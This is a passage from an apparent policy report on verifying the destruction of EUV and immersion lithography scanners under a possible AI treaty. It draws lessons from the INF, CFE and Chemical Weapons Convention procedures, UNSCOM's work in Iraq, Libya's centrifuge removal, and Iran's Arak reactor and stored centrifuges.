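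The other two arguments apply to scanners almost unchanged. Owners will object to breaking parts that permitted scanners could use, and ASML and ZEISS will want to protect their trade secrets. These are reasons to let the maker take modules back under supervision, or to shield the modules from view while a crew breaks them, but not to let the owner keep them.

Helms's objection was weak against a treaty meant to abolish a class of missiles. It would be much stronger against a scanner treaty with the same exceptions, because an owner can put a salvaged lens straight into another scanner of the same model.

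The CFE method of listing parts is still useful if the list includes the right parts. Its rule for artillery is the best model, because the negotiators considered which parts an owner could replace and required crews to destroy the others too. The list for an EUV scanner would need to include the stages and the source vessel as well as the optics. The CFE ban on building new equipment from listed parts would also apply, so nobody could use a retired ZEISS lens in a Chinese scanner.

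A single list of parts to destroy would not fit every scanner. INF had separate instructions for each type of missile and for its launcher, canister and transporter. START's procedure for bombers begins with cutting off the tail, but the B-2 has no tail section, so the parties agreed that neither side could eliminate such an aircraft until their joint commission had approved a different procedure. Under a similar rule, a state could not take a new scanner model off its inventory until the treaty body had decided which of its parts a crew must destroy.

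## How chemical plants, Iraqi factories and Iranian nuclear equipment were destroyed

A scanner is a production tool, not a weapon, so the closest precedents concern production equipment. Unlike a tank, a chemical reactor or a lathe has many peaceful uses, and an owner can usually cite some of them as a reason to keep it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets general rules for destroying weapons plants. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors decided machine by machine what to destroy, often without knowing what a machine had been used for. Libya let the United States remove its uranium enrichment equipment. Iran disabled the core of one reactor and put thousands of centrifuges into storage.

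### Specialized and standard equipment

Article V of the Convention obliges each member to destroy the plants that made chemical weapons or filled munitions with them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that this happens. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* divides the equipment in such a plant into two classes. Specialized equipment includes:

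- the main production train, such as reactors and purification equipment, and anything else that has touched the weapons chemical or would touch it if the plant ran;
- machines for filling munitions;
- anything else specially designed, built or installed to run the plant as a weapons plant, such as corrosion-resistant vessels, special air filters, custom-made control panels and "dedicated spares for specialized equipment".

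Standard equipment is anything the chemical industry generally uses that is not in the first class, plus items such as fire-fighting gear and telephones.

Under the definition, equipment can be specialized because of how it was used or how it was designed. An ordinary steel tank is specialized if it has held a nerve agent, and a custom-built control panel is specialized even if the plant never started.

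When a state destroys a whole chemical weapons plant, the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, Part V of the Verification Annex, requires it to physically destroy all the buildings and both the specialized and the standard equipment. The distinction between the two matters mainly when a state wants to convert a plant to peaceful use, because it then has to destroy only the specialized equipment. It also matters at factories that made only the non-chemical parts of munitions, such as empty shells. The owner must destroy equipment designed or used exclusively for those parts, including molds and dies, but may convert the standard equipment.

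Each state must also declare an inventory of specialized equipment and its spare parts. A scanner treaty needs the same rule for spare modules.

### The agreed plan and the inspections

The Convention never says what "physically destroyed" means. It has no minimum cuts like those for an SS-20 launcher or a tank, and each state chooses its own methods. Chemical plants differ too much for one set of instructions, so the control lies in a plan that other states must approve for each plant. The treaty text on the website Lewik gives a state 90 days to close its plants and a year to begin destroying them. Part V sets out the rest of the procedure:

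1. To close a plant, the owner disconnects the production equipment, blocks the pipes with metal plates and cuts off heavy transport.
2. Between 90 and 120 days after the treaty takes effect for the state, inspectors visit, check the inventory and attach seals.
3. They may return up to four times a year, normally with 48 hours' notice, and they choose which items to examine.
4. At least 180 days before destruction begins, the owner submits a detailed plan, which lists every item and proposes how inspectors should verify its destruction.
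5. At least 60 days before destruction begins, the owner and the OPCW's Executive Council should agree on a combined plan for destruction and verification.
6. Inspectors watch the work and confirm that the owner has destroyed each item on the inventory according to the plan.
7. The OPCW confirms the result, removes its seals and instruments, and ends its systematic inspections of the plant.

Any member of the Executive Council can object to a plan. If consultations fail, the dispute goes to the conference of all member states, but the owner can carry out the undisputed parts in the meantime. If the owner and the Council can't agree on verification, inspectors and instruments monitor the destruction continuously, so an owner who dislikes inspections has little to gain by stalling.

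Before destruction, the owner may carry out maintenance only for safety and may not replace any process equipment. A similar rule for scanners would stop a state from declaring a machine for retirement, then swapping its good projection optics for rejected ones and calling the work a repair. The six months between plan and destruction are a problem because they would give engineers time to take modules apart and copy them. Inspectors would have to seal the modules at the start of that period.

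The Convention also determines how quickly states disarm relative to each other. For the most dangerous chemicals, it measures each state's production capacity in tonnes and divides the ten years allowed for destruction into three periods. Each state must reduce its capacity to an agreed level by the end of the second period, in year eight, removing half of the excess in each of the first two periods. Suppose one state can make 100 tonnes a year, another can make 40, and the agreed level is 20. The larger producer gives up 40 tonnes of capacity in each of the first two periods and the smaller one gives up 10, so both have 20 tonnes left when the last period begins.

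The same schedule would partly ease the fear that a state that honestly destroys its scanners will fall behind a rival. The treaty would need to measure capacity in wafers per hour at a given resolution, because if it counted machines, a state could retire its slowest models first.

States have applied these rules on a large scale. According to a United Nations conference paper, 14 states declared 97 production facilities and had destroyed or converted all of them by the end of 2018. This count excludes any plants that states did not declare. India's national authority for the Convention, NACWC, lists 74 of the facilities as destroyed and 23 as converted, with seven of the converted sites still under OPCW monitoring.

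### Iraq's missile machines

Inspectors could not rely on Iraq's declarations. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless" of its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with ranges above 150 kilometers, and the facilities that made them. A UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, supervised the work until the end of 1998.

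Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, so UNSCOM had powers that a negotiated AI treaty would probably not grant. Its successor, UNMOVIC, wrote that later inspections were unlikely to be modelled on this authority to go anywhere at any time and inspect anything relevant. The Iraqi record is therefore a better guide to the decisions inspectors would face under an AI treaty than to the access they would have.

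An early dispute concerned the factories for the BADR-2000, a solid-fuel missile that Iraq had been developing. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992) reproduces two lists that UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, sent to Iraq in February 1992. One covered equipment and buildings that Iraq had to destroy, such as 300-gallon mixers, a machine for rolling motor cases, an X-ray chamber and a computer. The other covered items that Iraq might be allowed to reuse, such as milling and drilling machines and storage bunkers.

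Lathes were on both lists, with one computer-controlled lathe listed for destruction and two other lathes for possible reuse. UNSCOM identified these and other machines by the numbers on their seals, so Iraq could not substitute one lathe for another.

Ekéus would permit reuse only in exceptional cases, for a clearly identified civilian need and under special arrangements that included monitoring. He would make no decision until Iraq had accepted the UN's plan for long-term monitoring.

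Iraq replied that it could alter the BADR-2000 equipment to make fuel tanks, rubber insulation for the oil industry, and explosives for quarries and road building. It also wanted to use the equipment for a missile with a range of 100 kilometers, which was permitted. It called the alterations "absolutely irreversible", invited outside experts to examine the machines, and asked why it should destroy a machine that could be permanently prevented from producing weapons. In March, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz took the case to the Security Council. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraqi Defiance Raises UN Hackles*, he accused the UN of trying to destroy Iraq's civilian industry for political reasons.

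Ekéus conceded to reporters that the machines could make civilian goods such as hospital beds, but said they "can easily be reconverted" to make weapons (Aita (1992), in *Iraq to Face Unyielding UN Security Council*). He added that none had ever been part of a civilian industry. UNSCOM prevailed, and by April 1992 Iraq had destroyed the missile production tools and equipment it had initially declared, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996).

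The two sides disagreed about how long it would take to restore the equipment. Iraq claimed it could never be restored, and Ekéus thought it could be restored quickly, but neither side's letter contains an estimate. Iraq's proposal also shows why inspectors should give little weight to an owner's claim that a change is "irreversible", because equipment that could still make a 100-kilometer missile could probably have made parts for a longer-range one with little further work.

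Ekéus's argument from past use would not work for most scanners. A fab may print phone processors and AI chips on the same machine in the same week, so the machine's history is not a basis for deciding whether to destroy it. His argument about reconversion does apply, because if an owner offered to restrict a scanner to coarse patterns, inspectors would need to know how long undoing the change would take.

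### Machines spared on false declarations

In 1993, UNSCOM also began investigating missile production equipment whose military use Iraq consistently denied. By early 1995 it thought it had enough evidence, and by July it had the equipment destroyed or rendered harmless over Iraq's strong protest. In November, Iraq admitted that it had bought and used the equipment for banned activities.

UNSCOM made the opposite mistake with chemical equipment in 1995, when it exempted many items from destruction because of Iraq's declarations about their past use or intended purpose. The United Nations' *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) said in June that the destruction of Iraq's identified chemical production equipment was complete. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997) says that Iraq's declarations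 proved false. Between August and October 1997, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of another 325 pieces of production equipment and 125 analytical instruments. From 1991 to 1994, it had overseen the destruction of just over 100 pieces of production equipment at Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons site.

Iraq did not disclose 120 of the 325 pieces of equipment until August 1997. Its staff had removed those 120 from Muthanna before the first inspectors arrived in 1991. A fab's staff could likewise remove spare optics between the signing of a treaty and the first inventory, so inspectors should compare what they find with the makers' delivery records.

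Supplier records were also important in Iraq. UNSCOM suspected a biological weapons program partly because former suppliers reported large sales of equipment and growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. Tracing these purchases was slow because they involved many companies and governments. ASML and ZEISS between them know of nearly every EUV scanner and set of EUV optics they have delivered. Used scanners and salvaged parts would be harder to trace, especially for immersion models.

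Iraq also destroyed a great deal in secret. It later told the Security Council, in a letter quoted in a document from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, that it had kept no written or visual records because it had not expected to have to prove the destruction to anyone. According to the same document, Iraq diverted and hid some missile production tooling that it had set aside for destruction.

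Iraq claimed to have destroyed and buried nine truckloads of missile engine parts and the means of producing them at a site called Al Alam. When inspectors dug there in September 1997, everything they found fitted into one 12-ton vehicle. The remains accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the major engine components that Iraq said it had destroyed there. Iraq then said that it had secretly dug up most of the components in 1992 and melted them down. That may have been true, but nobody can tell from melted metal how many engines it came from.

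Inspectors had more success with the missiles themselves, in some cases by finding a numbered part of the engine. They eventually identified engine remains from 83 of the 85 missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own. A serial number on each module of a scanner would not identify the mirrors inside. Each mirror would need its own mark, which inspectors would have to read before the crew broke the mirror.

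### The demolition of Al Hakam

Al Hakam, in the desert southwest of Baghdad, was Iraq's main site for making biological weapons. Iraq had turned it into a civilian plant by the time inspectors first arrived in 1991. It was using, or trying to use, the equipment that had produced biological agents to make yeast for animal feed. Iraq kept expanding the plant until 1995, when it admitted that it had built Al Hakam to make biological weapons.

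UNSCOM then decided to have the whole site destroyed. According to a United Nations press release (1996), the site had about 20 large buildings spread over three by six kilometers. Over more than a month, Iraqi workers blew up every building while a team of 20 people from seven countries supervised. The workers badly damaged several hundred pieces of equipment and then set them in concrete to prevent repair. They also removed the water, sewage and electrical systems, but left the roads so that inspectors could return and check that nobody was rebuilding.

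The workers' sequence is worth copying for scanners. If a crew only pours concrete around an intact module, the owner may be able to dig it out. Breaking the mirrors first makes recovering the module pointless, and the concrete then keeps anyone from collecting the smaller parts.

Even at Al Hakam, UNSCOM returned furniture, air conditioners, chillers and other equipment with civilian uses to Iraq instead of destroying it. Inspectors tagged the most important items so they could track them.

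Inspectors destroyed less at other sites. The United Nations' *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) describes what happened at a veterinary vaccine plant that Iraq had used to make botulinum toxin. Inspectors linked about 40 pieces of equipment to the toxin, mainly through Iraq's declarations, staff recollections and sampling, and had them destroyed. They also disabled the air-handling system, which the plant needed for work with dangerous microbes. They tagged the remaining fermenters, centrifuges and freeze dryers and left them in place. UNSCOM destroyed nothing at factories and institutes that had not directly taken part in biological weapons research or production, but it monitored them.

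UNSCOM required the destruction of equipment with a known part in the program, took custody of a few items such as aerosol devices, and monitored much of the rest. The choice between destruction and monitoring depended on how a machine had been used, so the crew destroyed some fermenters from the vaccine plant and left others, although all of them could grow bacteria.

The air-handling system is the closest Iraqi counterpart to a scanner's projection optics, because disabling it made the rest of the plant much less useful for weapons. But an engineering company could probably rebuild an air system far sooner than anyone could replace a set of EUV mirrors.

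Monitoring was the weak part of this arrangement because it depended on inspectors staying in Iraq. Inspections stopped in 1998 and did not resume until November 2002, so for four years nobody outside Iraq could be sure how the tagged equipment was being used. UNMOVIC checked the monitored sites in 2003 and found no evidence of banned activity. Scanners retired by storage would raise the same doubt about their use if a treaty partner expelled the inspectors.

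### Libya's centrifuges

Libya made classification much easier by giving up nearly everything. In December 2003, it renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programs after secret talks with the United States and Britain. It had bought designs and parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

In January 2004, an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment from Libya to Oak Ridge, a nuclear research site in Tennessee. The cargo included centrifuge parts and missile guidance sets. A ship took much of the remaining equipment in March. Whether an item had to be removed depended on why Libya had bought it. Libya had bought the centrifuges for a weapons program and had no civilian industry that needed them, so nobody had to argue over individual machines.

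Removing equipment is fast, and the state that gives it up needs a new supplier to restore its program, but removal does not destroy the equipment. President George W. Bush viewed some of the Libyan equipment at Oak Ridge that July. The country that receives the equipment can study it, and other states have to trust that country to keep it locked away.

Makers would learn nothing new from getting their own scanner modules back, but a treaty body would have to stop ASML from, for example, refurbishing a returned stage and selling it to another fab. China and the United States would be very unlikely to agree to ship scanners to each other, so the Netherlands or an international depot would be a more plausible destination.

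Libya was also an easy case because many of its centrifuge parts were still in their crates and its program was far from producing enriched uranium. A state with a working chip industry would have much more to lose.

### Iran's reactor vessel and its stored centrifuges

Iran was building a heavy-water reactor near the city of Arak that could have produced plutonium for weapons. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers allowed Iran to redesign the reactor to produce much less plutonium, but Iran first had to remove the calandria, the vessel at the reactor's core whose tubes would have held the fuel. Crews filled the calandria's openings with concrete in January 2016, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that it was unusable.

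The test here was whether the reactor could work without the part. Iran kept the building and much of the other equipment because the new design needed them.

In January 2019, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Ali Akbar Salehi, said on Iranian television that the country had secretly bought duplicates of the tubes. He said Iran had not told the other side because they would have demanded that Iran fill the duplicates with concrete too. The claim rests on his word, and he had a political motive to persuade critics at home that Iran had given up less than they believed.

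If Salehi was telling the truth, the inspectors confirmed what the deal required but missed the spare tubes. In terms of the formula for scanner modules, N − d + s, they verified the number destroyed (d) without knowing the number of spares (s). The spare tubes alone would not have been enough to restore the old reactor, because the calandria also has a large outer vessel that Iran would have had to make or buy. The reactor had still not started operating when Israel bombed it in June 2025.

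Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules, such tubes would have counted as dedicated spares, and Iran would have had to declare and destroy them. An owner can still lie under this rule, but hiding a spare becomes a violation, and inspectors have a reason to ask the supplier how many copies it sold.

The deal let Iran keep most of its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. Iran cut the number installed from about 19,000 to 6,104 and stored the rest at its Natanz enrichment plant under the agency's monitoring. It was allowed to replace broken machines with stored ones. American officials estimated that the whole package, which also removed most of Iran's enriched uranium, lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

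The United States left the deal in 2018. From 2019, Iran reinstalled some of the stored machines, including centrifuges more advanced than those it had been allowed to run. Storage had worked as long as both sides wanted the deal. After that, monitoring could show other states that machines were leaving storage, but it couldn't stop Iran from removing them.

Iran would have lost more if its centrifuges had been destroyed instead of stored, and requiring this might have made the deal impossible. Destroying them would also have achieved less than destroying EUV scanners, because Iran could build centrifuges itself. For a state that cannot make scanners, the difference between storing them and destroying them is much larger.

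### Would scanner modules count as specialized?

The Convention's definition can be adapted to scanners. The contact test would cover anything that handles the light between the source and the wafer, or that positions the mask and wafer during exposure. The design test would cover anything built specially for an advanced scanner. Fabs that make only chips the treaty does not limit would replace ordinary industry as the point of comparison. The table applies these tests, though its entries are judgments that drafters could dispute.

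| Equipment | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EUV projection optics, illuminator and collector | Specialized | They handle EUV light, and ordinary fabs have no use for them |
| EUV source vessel and droplet generator | Specialized | ASML built them to produce EUV light |
| EUV drive laser | Specialized | Carbon dioxide lasers are common, but TRUMPF designed this one for EUV sources |
| EUV wafer and mask stages | Specialized, with room for dispute | They position the wafer and mask, but some of their parts may fit other scanners |
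| Immersion lens, hood and stages | Disputed | They handle the light or position the wafer, but fabs also use them for ordinary chips |
| Excimer laser | Standard | Older scanners without immersion use the same kind of laser |
| Vacuum pumps, chillers and power supplies | Standard | Many industries use them |
| Spare modules | Same class as the module they replace | The Convention treats dedicated spares as specialized |

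The distinction works well for EUV if the treaty bans all EUV production, because every important module then has a purpose that ordinary fabs do not share. If the treaty lets some EUV scanners keep running, the owner can argue that the modules are normal equipment in a permitted industry. Owners of immersion scanners can make this argument whatever the treaty says about EUV, because fabs use the same machines to make chips for car electronics and, with multiple exposures, AI chips.

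A scanner treaty should therefore define specialized modules by what they can do. For example, it could list every module that fits a scanner capable of printing below a given half-pitch with a given overlay. The list would apply regardless of which chips a scanner had printed, so inspectors would not need to reconstruct the scanner's history as they tried to in Iraq. Owners could still use listed modules in permitted scanners, but modules from a retired scanner would have to be destroyed or placed in the treaty body's custody.

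Applied literally to a retired scanner, the Convention would require the owner to destroy its pumps and chillers too, and even the fab around it. That makes little sense when the rest of the fab can keep making permitted chips. UNSCOM set a better model for standard equipment at Al Hakam, where it returned chillers to Iraq and tagged only the items that might matter later.

Some parts, such as sensors and motors from a wafer stage, will not fit clearly into either class. The exemptions that UNSCOM granted in 1995 are a reason to treat these parts as specialized until the owner proves otherwise. Destroying a harmless motor costs only the price of replacing it, but wrongly releasing a stage could keep another scanner running for years.

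## What inspectors recorded when missiles, tanks and chemical weapons were destroyed

An inspector who watches a crew destroy a machine can confirm that it was destroyed and when, but other evidence is needed to show whether the owner has another one or removed the best parts beforehand. Inspectors produced thousands of reports under the INF, CFE and chemical weapons treaties, in states that had agreed to let their rivals watch. An AI treaty would rest on the same kind of consent, so these records are a better guide to it than UNSCOM's work in a defeated country.

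Most public information about the INF inspections comes from the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the Pentagon set up in 1988 to inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors at American ones. Harahan wrote *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* as the agency's historian. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* takes much of its account of the inspections from Harahan, so agreement between the two adds little independent confirmation.

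### From the first notice to the signed report

By June 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Neither side could destroy a missile or launcher unless inspectors from the other were there to record it. The Americans sent 129 teams to watch Soviet eliminations. Harahan and Richter describe the procedure:

1. The owner announced the place and the estimated dates at least 30 days ahead.
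2. The other side gave 72 hours' notice before its team entered the country.
3. Escorts met the team at an agreed airport, examined its equipment and took it to the site.
4. The team received the work schedule and compared it with the announcement.
5. The inspectors confirmed the type and number of the items.
6. They watched the crew destroy each item and could object if it departed from the required steps.
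7. If something looked wrong and the escorts could not explain it, an escort photographed it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print.
8. The inspectors wrote a report in English and Russian, and the leaders of both teams signed it.

A round of eliminations lasted about ten days on average, according to Richter, and an elimination team could have up to 20 members. Inspectors could note an ambiguity in the report and escorts could add comments, but the governments judged compliance, as they later did under START.

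The inspectors used simple tools. Harahan lists measuring tapes, portable scales, flashlights, compasses, tamper-indicating seals and two Polaroid cameras per team. These tools were adequate because both sides had agreed in advance what each missile should look like. In the summer of 1988, one American team measured all six Soviet missile types, and later teams used its figures as their standard.

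With similar reference data for scanner modules, inspectors could detect an empty housing but not a rejected mirror, which may weigh exactly as much as a good one.

In some cases the inspectors' account was nearly the only evidence. The Soviet Union destroyed 72 of its SS-20s by launching them, which left no wreckage at the launch site to examine. If the inspectors had misidentified a missile before launch, nobody could have corrected the mistake. Smelting scanner parts on the day they are broken would create the same problem, so inspectors would do better to keep the broken mirrors under seal until both governments have accepted the report.

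### Mismatches and disputes at the sites

At Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, where the United States cut up its cruise missiles, Soviet inspectors noticed that only one of several training missiles contained a fuel bladder for practicing fueling. They spent about an hour asking why. On another occasion, some launch canisters were 20 inches shorter than the one in the treaty's official photograph, and the inspectors wanted to know whether the Americans had more models than they had declared. The American escort who tells the story says the inspectors accepted the explanations and noted the differences in their report.

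Scanner inspectors would meet such mismatches constantly, because fabs upgrade their machines over the years and technicians replace modules. A photograph of a typical machine would therefore help them much less than ASML's service data on the individual machine.

The most serious dispute that Harahan describes was about missile production. The plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and continued to assemble the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile. Richter notes that their second stages differed in length by only a few centimeters. Up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant and checked departing vehicles that were big enough to carry a banned missile. They also had the right to X-ray missiles in their canisters, but technicians did not finish installing the equipment until January 1990.

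That February, Soviet officials raised concerns about radiation safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of the images on magnetic tape. On March 1 they announced that a railcar with a missile was about to leave. The Americans asked to X-ray it. The Soviets replied that the two sides had not yet agreed that the system was ready, and the railcar waited in a building under American observation for more than a week. On March 9 the Soviets took it away without a scan, and two more railcars followed. The American commander got one canister opened so his team could look inside. The US secretary of state protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and by the end of the month the system was working.

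The treaty had been in force for 21 months by then. Until the X-ray system worked, inspectors had to rely on their eyes and measuring tapes to tell the two missiles apart. A scanner treaty could avoid this gap by barring destruction until both sides had tested the instruments and agreed who kept the data. The Soviet worry about magnetic tape would certainly return, because an image of the inside of a scanner's source or stage might reveal trade secrets.

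The SS-25 caused a second problem. The Soviets converted some SS-20 bases to house it, and a closed canister there might have hidden an SS-20. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so the two gave off different patterns of neutrons. In 1989 a special American team took reference measurements at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base. Later teams measured the canisters from outside and compared the results. If a reading differed from the reference by more than 50 percent, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened whatever the reading, so an owner who planned to deceive the detector still risked being caught.

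Disputes were also uncommon under the CFE treaty. *The CFE Treaty*, a chapter in the On-Site Inspection Agency's history of that treaty, reports that they arose in fewer than 50 of more than 2,500 inspections, or less than 2 percent. This may be partly because inspectors were asked to check things that are hard to dispute, such as whether a gun barrel had been cut in two.

### Why the tank rules became easier

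According to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the CFE treaty's inspection rules, states could inspect the destruction of weapons as often as they wished, and the owner had no right to refuse. Inspectors could stay for the whole working period, but usually found this too expensive. A team typically came at the start and recorded serial numbers or marked the items, so that inspectors could look for the same numbers or marks on the pieces afterwards. A single mark on a scanner mirror might not survive the breaking, so inspectors would have to mark the glass in several places.

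In May 1993, less than a year after the treaty took effect, its members relaxed the rules on cutting tanks. Their standing committee in Vienna, the Joint Consultative Group (1993), approved additional ways to destroy tanks and other armored vehicles, though states could still use the original methods. The table compares the cuts for a tank.

| Part | Original rule | Alternatives added in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
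| Breech | Weld the block to the ring in two places, or cut one side of the ring | Weld the wedge to the block in two places, or cut a slot through at least half the length of one side of the block |
| Barrel | Cut in two within 100 mm of the breech ring | Cut in two within 200 mm, or cut a slot at least 150 mm long within 1,000 mm |
| Turret opening | Remove two sections of the rim | Remove one section, or slice off the deck of the hull from the front to behind the opening |
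| Final drives | Cut the openings out of both sides of the hull | Cut out one side only, or remove at least 800 mm from the middle of the hull |

The decision gives no reasons. *The CFE Treaty* mentions that the committee approved modified procedures for Russia, probably meaning these. The obvious motive is to save work, since most of the alternatives require fewer or shorter cuts. *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) reports that Russia repeatedly complained about the cost of the prescribed methods, though for a separate group of weapons.

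The committee also rewrote the rule on explosives, which had specified where crews should place four charges. The new rule requires only that they place charges inside and outside the tank, and lists the damage the charges should cause, including a cracked hull and turret, a wrecked engine mounting and a ruined gun. It also lets crews destroy the hull, turret and gun tube separately, so it is more important to record which parts came from the same tank.

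The easier methods probably did little harm, because the damage they left out was mostly redundant. Scanner owners would press for similar relief once their crews had broken the first few dozen machines, and granting it could be dangerous. Suppose a relaxed rule required crews to break only one of the six mirrors in each set of EUV projection optics and let the owner choose which. An owner with six retired sets could break a different mirror in each, leaving five intact mirrors for every position. Those would make five complete sets if someone could realign them. Any committee that can approve new methods should have to consider what could be rebuilt from the whole batch of machines, as well as from a single one.

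### How many weapons the CFE states destroyed

*The CFE Treaty* counts 50,170 items by the November 1995 deadline, including more than 19,200 tanks. Wallner counts 47,424, which he says was 95 percent of what the treaty required. His percentage implies a required total of about 49,900. The members together slightly exceeded that total according to the American figure in *The CFE Treaty*, but fell short of it according to Wallner's German figure. The two sources also differ on the number of inspections, which Wallner puts at 2,351. Both are well informed, and inspectors were at the sites, but their weapons totals differ by more than 2,700 and neither source explains why.

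The day after the treaty's deadline, Clinton said in his *Statement on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty* (1995) that the members had destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. But the official total also includes weapons that states had converted, reclassified or put on display. Wallner adds that Germany met a substantial part of its obligation by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies. An exported scanner can print chips just as well as before, so a scanner treaty should publish separate totals for destroyed, converted and transferred machines.

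Some countries also failed to follow the procedures, sent incorrect notifications or lacked the resources to carry out the treaty, according to *Conventional Arms Control* (1993), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia missed their quotas in 1995. Belarus had stopped work for months because of the cost. Russia and Ukraine had not settled how to divide the Black Sea Fleet and the ground weapons that belonged to it. Wallner considers that Russia had met its obligations if those ground weapons are left out. Inspectors at destruction sites could not have resolved which state owned them.

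Another difficulty was that former Warsaw Pact members began inspecting one another's reductions, which left NATO unable to check some of them. In response, NATO offered to coordinate the visits and invited Eastern inspectors onto its own teams, and 165 had taken part by the deadline. Four Eastern states never carried out an inspection of their own. An AI treaty might easily have members with no engineer who has worked on a scanner. Mixed teams would let those members see the evidence for themselves and make it harder for friendly states to approve each other's work without looking closely.

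### Chemical weapons under constant watch

The Chemical Weapons Convention went further than either treaty. OPCW inspectors were at a plant around the clock while it was destroying munitions. They checked the declared stockpile in storage, counted munitions as they entered the plant, followed the process through windows, cameras and instrument readings, and could have samples analyzed to confirm which chemical the munitions contained. Much of this observation was indirect from the start, because nobody could stand next to a rocket full of nerve agent while a machine cut it open.

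It made sense for inspectors to be present constantly because one liter of sarin looks like another. If they left a storage tank unwatched for a night, they could no longer be sure that it held the same liquid. A scanner carries the same risk of substitution once technicians start taking it apart, so inspectors would need to stay day and night from then on.

In July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, at a depot in Kentucky. The OPCW confirmed that this completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. The work had taken 26 years, and the United States finished 11 years after the final deadline. The delay did not reduce the inspectors' confidence in what they had seen, but it meant that weapons existed for far longer than the treaty allowed.

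### What inspectors had no chance to see

That achievement covers only the weapons that countries declared. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries helped ship the chemicals out, and by January 2016 the last had been destroyed under OPCW verification. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The OPCW had been questioning the declaration since 2014, and Syria amended it many times. Of 26 issues the OPCW raised, 19 were still open when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In 2025 the OPCW put the number of suspected chemical weapons sites at more than 100.

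The inspectors who watched the destruction of Syria's declared chemicals could confirm that all 1,300 tonnes had been destroyed, but their reports did not cover chemicals that Syria had not declared.

The Soviet Union kept tanks off the list without lying about them. CFE covered only the territory between the Atlantic and the Urals. According to *Reduction Years*, another chapter of the On-Site Inspection Agency's history, the Soviets moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment out of this area before they signed the treaty in November 1990. They also reassigned tanks and guns to naval infantry and coastal defense units, which they claimed the treaty did not cover. NATO insisted that the equipment counted regardless of which unit held it.

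The dispute held up ratification until June 1991, when the Soviets agreed to count the naval and coastal weapons and to destroy an equal number of others. They also promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the pieces they had moved, about a quarter of the total. This promise was politically but not legally binding. NATO had no right to send inspectors beyond the Urals and had to rely on satellites. Russia had done about a third of the work by the deadline at the end of 1995. The other members later agreed that, under certain conditions, it could leave vehicles outdoors with their hoods raised until they decayed.

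If a scanner treaty counted only the machines in commercial fabs on the day of signature, a government would have an incentive to transfer some of them beforehand to a military laboratory or a friendly neighboring country. The treaty could block both moves by counting machines worldwide, whoever holds them, as of a date before the negotiations began.

Some missiles also escaped INF inspection because the treaty bound only the two superpowers. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria owned SS-23s, the same type that the Soviets were destroying. Richter notes that these states and their successors destroyed their missiles by their own decision between 1991 and 2002. The equivalent for scanners would be machines that a company from a member state owns in a country that has not joined the treaty.

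In the Caucasus, no state would accept responsibility for some of the Soviet equipment. When the Soviet Union collapsed, its successors agreed to divide its obligations, but in December 1992 their declarations fell 2,608 tanks and armored vehicles short of the Soviet total. Militias held some of the weapons, fighting had wrecked others, and departing Russian troops had left some behind as scrap. Armenia and Azerbaijan wanted credit for vehicles lost in battle, which the treaty did not allow, and war kept inspectors away. Two years later the gap was still 1,933. A fab in a war zone, or one whose owner had gone bankrupt, could leave scanners unaccounted for in the same way, though in smaller numbers. A simple remedy is to make each state responsible for the scanners on its territory, regardless of who owns them.

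Parts can also be removed before the inspectors arrive. Soviet and American crews took out the exempted warheads and guidance systems before sending their missiles to be destroyed, so the signed reports could not show where those parts went.

For EUV scanners, inspectors would have one advantage that all these treaties lacked, because they could start from ASML's count of 340 machines. If K scanners are still in permitted use and inspectors have seen D destroyed, then

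340 − K − D

machines are missing, and the owners have to explain each of them. The OPCW had no such independent total for Syria's sarin. The check does not cover spare modules, however, and it would be weaker for immersion scanners.

### The workload for a few hundred scanners

A few hundred scanners is far fewer than 2,692 missiles or some 50,000 conventional weapons, but each scanner would take more time. The INF teams often dealt with missiles in batches, and the 129 American teams averaged about 14 missiles each, plus launchers and other equipment.

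Suppose a treaty required the destruction of 300 EUV scanners and one team spent ten days on each, which is a guess. The work would take 3,000 team-days, about 2.3 times what 129 visits of ten days would have required. If each team could spend 200 days a year in the field, five teams could finish in three years. If inspectors had to be present from when a scanner went offline until its last module was destroyed, and that took two months, the treaty would need 30 teams to finish in the same three years. With ten people per team, that would be 300 inspectors. American planners expected to need up to 400 people for INF inspections and escorts combined, so even the larger inspection force would be similar in scale to what they planned.

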